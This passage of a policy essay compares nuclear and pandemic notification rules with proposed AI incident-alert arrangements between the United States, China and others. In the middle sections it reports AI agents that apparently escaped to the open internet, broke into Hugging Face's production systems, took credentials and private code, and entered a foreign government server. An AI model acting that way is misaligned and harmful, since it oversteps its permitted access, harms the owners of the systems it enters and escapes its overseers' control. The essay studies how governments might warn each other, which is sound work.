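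This record suggests some simple precautions. The AI channel could carry a test message every week and notices of large cybersecurity exercises, so that staff on both sides use it when nothing is wrong. Each government could authorise its duty officers to acknowledge a message without commenting on it. The channel should also keep running if trade talks stop. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, which might eventually provide a second route.

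### The nuclear convention that followed Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, set off radiation alarms, and Swedish officials soon traced the contamination to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

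Experts from about 60 governments then met in Vienna, at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in four weeks. Governments adopted it on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it came into force in October. The United States, China and the Soviet Union all signed at once. The convention works in four steps:

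1. **Threshold.** It applies to an accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another state.
2. **First notice.** The state where the accident happened must "forthwith" tell the states that are or may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. It must also tell the IAEA. The notice gives the nature of the accident, the time and the exact place.
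3. **Further information.** The state then sends what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken, with updates as the situation changes. It must also respond promptly to requests for more.
4. **Contact points.** Every party names an office that others can reach at any hour.

Several of these features would suit AI. The duty to notify begins before anyone knows the cause. Governments owe it mainly to countries in danger, so they do not have to describe every domestic failure to their rivals. The contact points would also resolve the staffing question that the United States and China have left open.

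The convention left out terms that governments would not accept. It does not oblige them to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. It also has no penalties, and its threshold for reporting is vague. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments for information, and none admitted to being the source. Researchers later concluded that the cloud had probably come from the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied this. The levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to threaten health, so Russian officials could have argued that the convention did not apply even if they had accepted the finding.

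Chernobyl and the ruthenium cloud both came to light because instruments in other countries detected the radiation. This puts pressure on a government to disclose a nuclear accident, since it is unlikely to keep the accident secret by staying silent. AI agents also leave traces, but when Hugging Face detected agents intruding on its systems, it could not tell whose they were. GovAI's proposal to make agents traceable to whoever runs them would partly serve the same purpose as radiation monitors. Without that traceability, a government could more easily stay quiet about an AI incident.

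### Four questions about an outbreak

Disease outbreaks are a closer parallel to AI incidents, because an outbreak may look trivial at first and nobody can list every future disease. The World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote its International Health Regulations after China was slow to disclose the SARS outbreak that began in late 2002. WHO staff prepared the drafts, governments negotiated over them, and the WHO's members adopted the final version in 2005. The regulations bind 196 states.

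A few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, always require a notice. For other events, a national office asks four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. The state has 48 hours to assess an urgent event, so the process can take three days. A state that cannot yet answer the questions may consult the WHO in confidence. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as news stories, and ask a government to confirm them. The government should reply within 24 hours.

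Haustein and colleagues tested how consistently officials apply the questions. In 2009 they sent ten fictional events to the national offices of 193 countries, and 74% replied. An expert panel thought five of the events required a notice, and for a typical one of these, 82% of the offices agreed. For the events that the panel thought did not require a notice, only about half of the offices agreed. Using the questions seems to be a good way to catch serious events, but it produces many unnecessary notices.

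That study shows how officials use the test when nothing is at stake for them. In real outbreaks, compliance has been uneven. The United States told the WHO about a new strain of swine flu in April 2009 within days of identifying the first case. But the WHO learned of the outbreak that became the Covid-19 pandemic from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority on 31 December 2019. It asked China for details on 1 January and got them on the 3rd, about a day late. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus more than a week before one of them published the sequence on 11 January, apparently without official permission.

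States that report promptly may suffer for it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of Covid-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that it was being punished for its skill at detecting the variant. Under the International Health Regulations, states are supposed to justify restrictions that go beyond the WHO's advice, but the WHO cannot make them lift any. If a government reported that a model had escaped from one of its AI companies, other countries could likewise ban that company's models.

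#### The Hugging Face breach under the same test

An AI version needs only small changes. The first two questions can stay much as they are. The third would be whether agents could reach computers in other countries. The fourth is about overreaction by other governments, which for AI would include mistaking the event for an attack. The table applies the questions to the Hugging Face breach on two dates, using what OpenAI knew at the time.

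| Question | 5 July: agents have taken over an internal service | 20 July: OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm serious? | No | Probably: the agents obtained credentials and private code |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes |
| Could it spread to other countries? | Arguably: agents had reached the internet in May | Yes |
| Could another government mistake it for an attack, or respond with restrictions? | Unlikely | Possibly |
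| Result | Borderline | Notify |

The answer on 20 July is clear but not very useful, because the United States would have had until 23 July to warn other governments (48 hours for assessment and 24 for the notice), and OpenAI told the public two days before that deadline. A notice based on the events of 5 July would have been due by 8 July, the day agents got back onto the open internet and three days before they entered Hugging Face's production systems. But the decision to send it would have depended on the third question, which Haustein's results suggest officials would have disagreed on.

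The Medicare breach passes the test much more easily, with at least three questions answered yes. By 12 August OpenAI knew that an agent had unexpectedly entered a foreign government's server, and another government might well have taken that for espionage. All of this assumes that OpenAI would have told American officials as soon as it knew.

Allies can tolerate unnecessary notices because they lose only a little time, but each one sent between the United States and China could reveal something useful to a rival. The two countries would probably do better to begin with the equivalent of the smallpox list, a few events that always require a notice. One entry could be an AI agent getting into a computer belonging to the other country's government or essential services without anyone having instructed it to. They could also copy the WHO's right to ask questions, so that a victim who suspected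 foreign AI agents could send a query and expect a reply within a day.

### Agreements open to other countries

A channel between the United States and China would not have helped Australia. Three other efforts could eventually cover more countries, but none yet works as an alert system.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron, comes closest to a system for alerts between governments. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft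 did, so a French official might hear about an American incident from the company involved even if the US government said nothing. The signatories would first have to agree on what counts as serious and whom to tell.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly rich democracies that includes the United States but not China. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) lists 29 items of information for an incident report, only some of them compulsory, including details of the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. OECD staff and an expert group drafted it, drawing on existing incident databases and on the way governments record product recalls. The framework would help countries compare their records, but it is voluntary and doesn't provide contacts for governments to call when an incident happens.

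The most ambitious proposal is a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. It is also the least developed, and governments would have to write it. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree on such a framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Four days earlier, Trump had told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

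| Arrangement | Who drafted it | Who has joined | Who is outside | Duty to warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear notification convention, 1986 | Government experts, at the IAEA | Most countries with nuclear power, including the US, China and Russia | Mainly countries without reactors | At once, to states that may be affected |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | WHO staff, then governments | 196 states | Almost nobody | Within 24 hours of assessment |
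| US–China channel, 2026 | The two governments | The US and China | Everyone else | No published rule |
| Paris Call, 2026 | A French initiative | Six countries and ten companies | The US, China, Google and Meta | A promise without a deadline |
| OECD reporting framework, 2025 | OECD staff and experts | Anyone may use it | China is not a member | None |
| UN framework | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Trump opposes global rules | None |

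Trump objects to regulation that would constrain AI, but a duty to warn need not do that. Drafters finished the nuclear convention in four weeks partly because they left reactor safety standards for later, and governments did not adopt a treaty on those standards until 1994. An AI agreement that covered only the first notice of an incident would leave each country free to develop models as fast as it liked. It would also require little of Washington and Beijing beyond what they have already promised each other.
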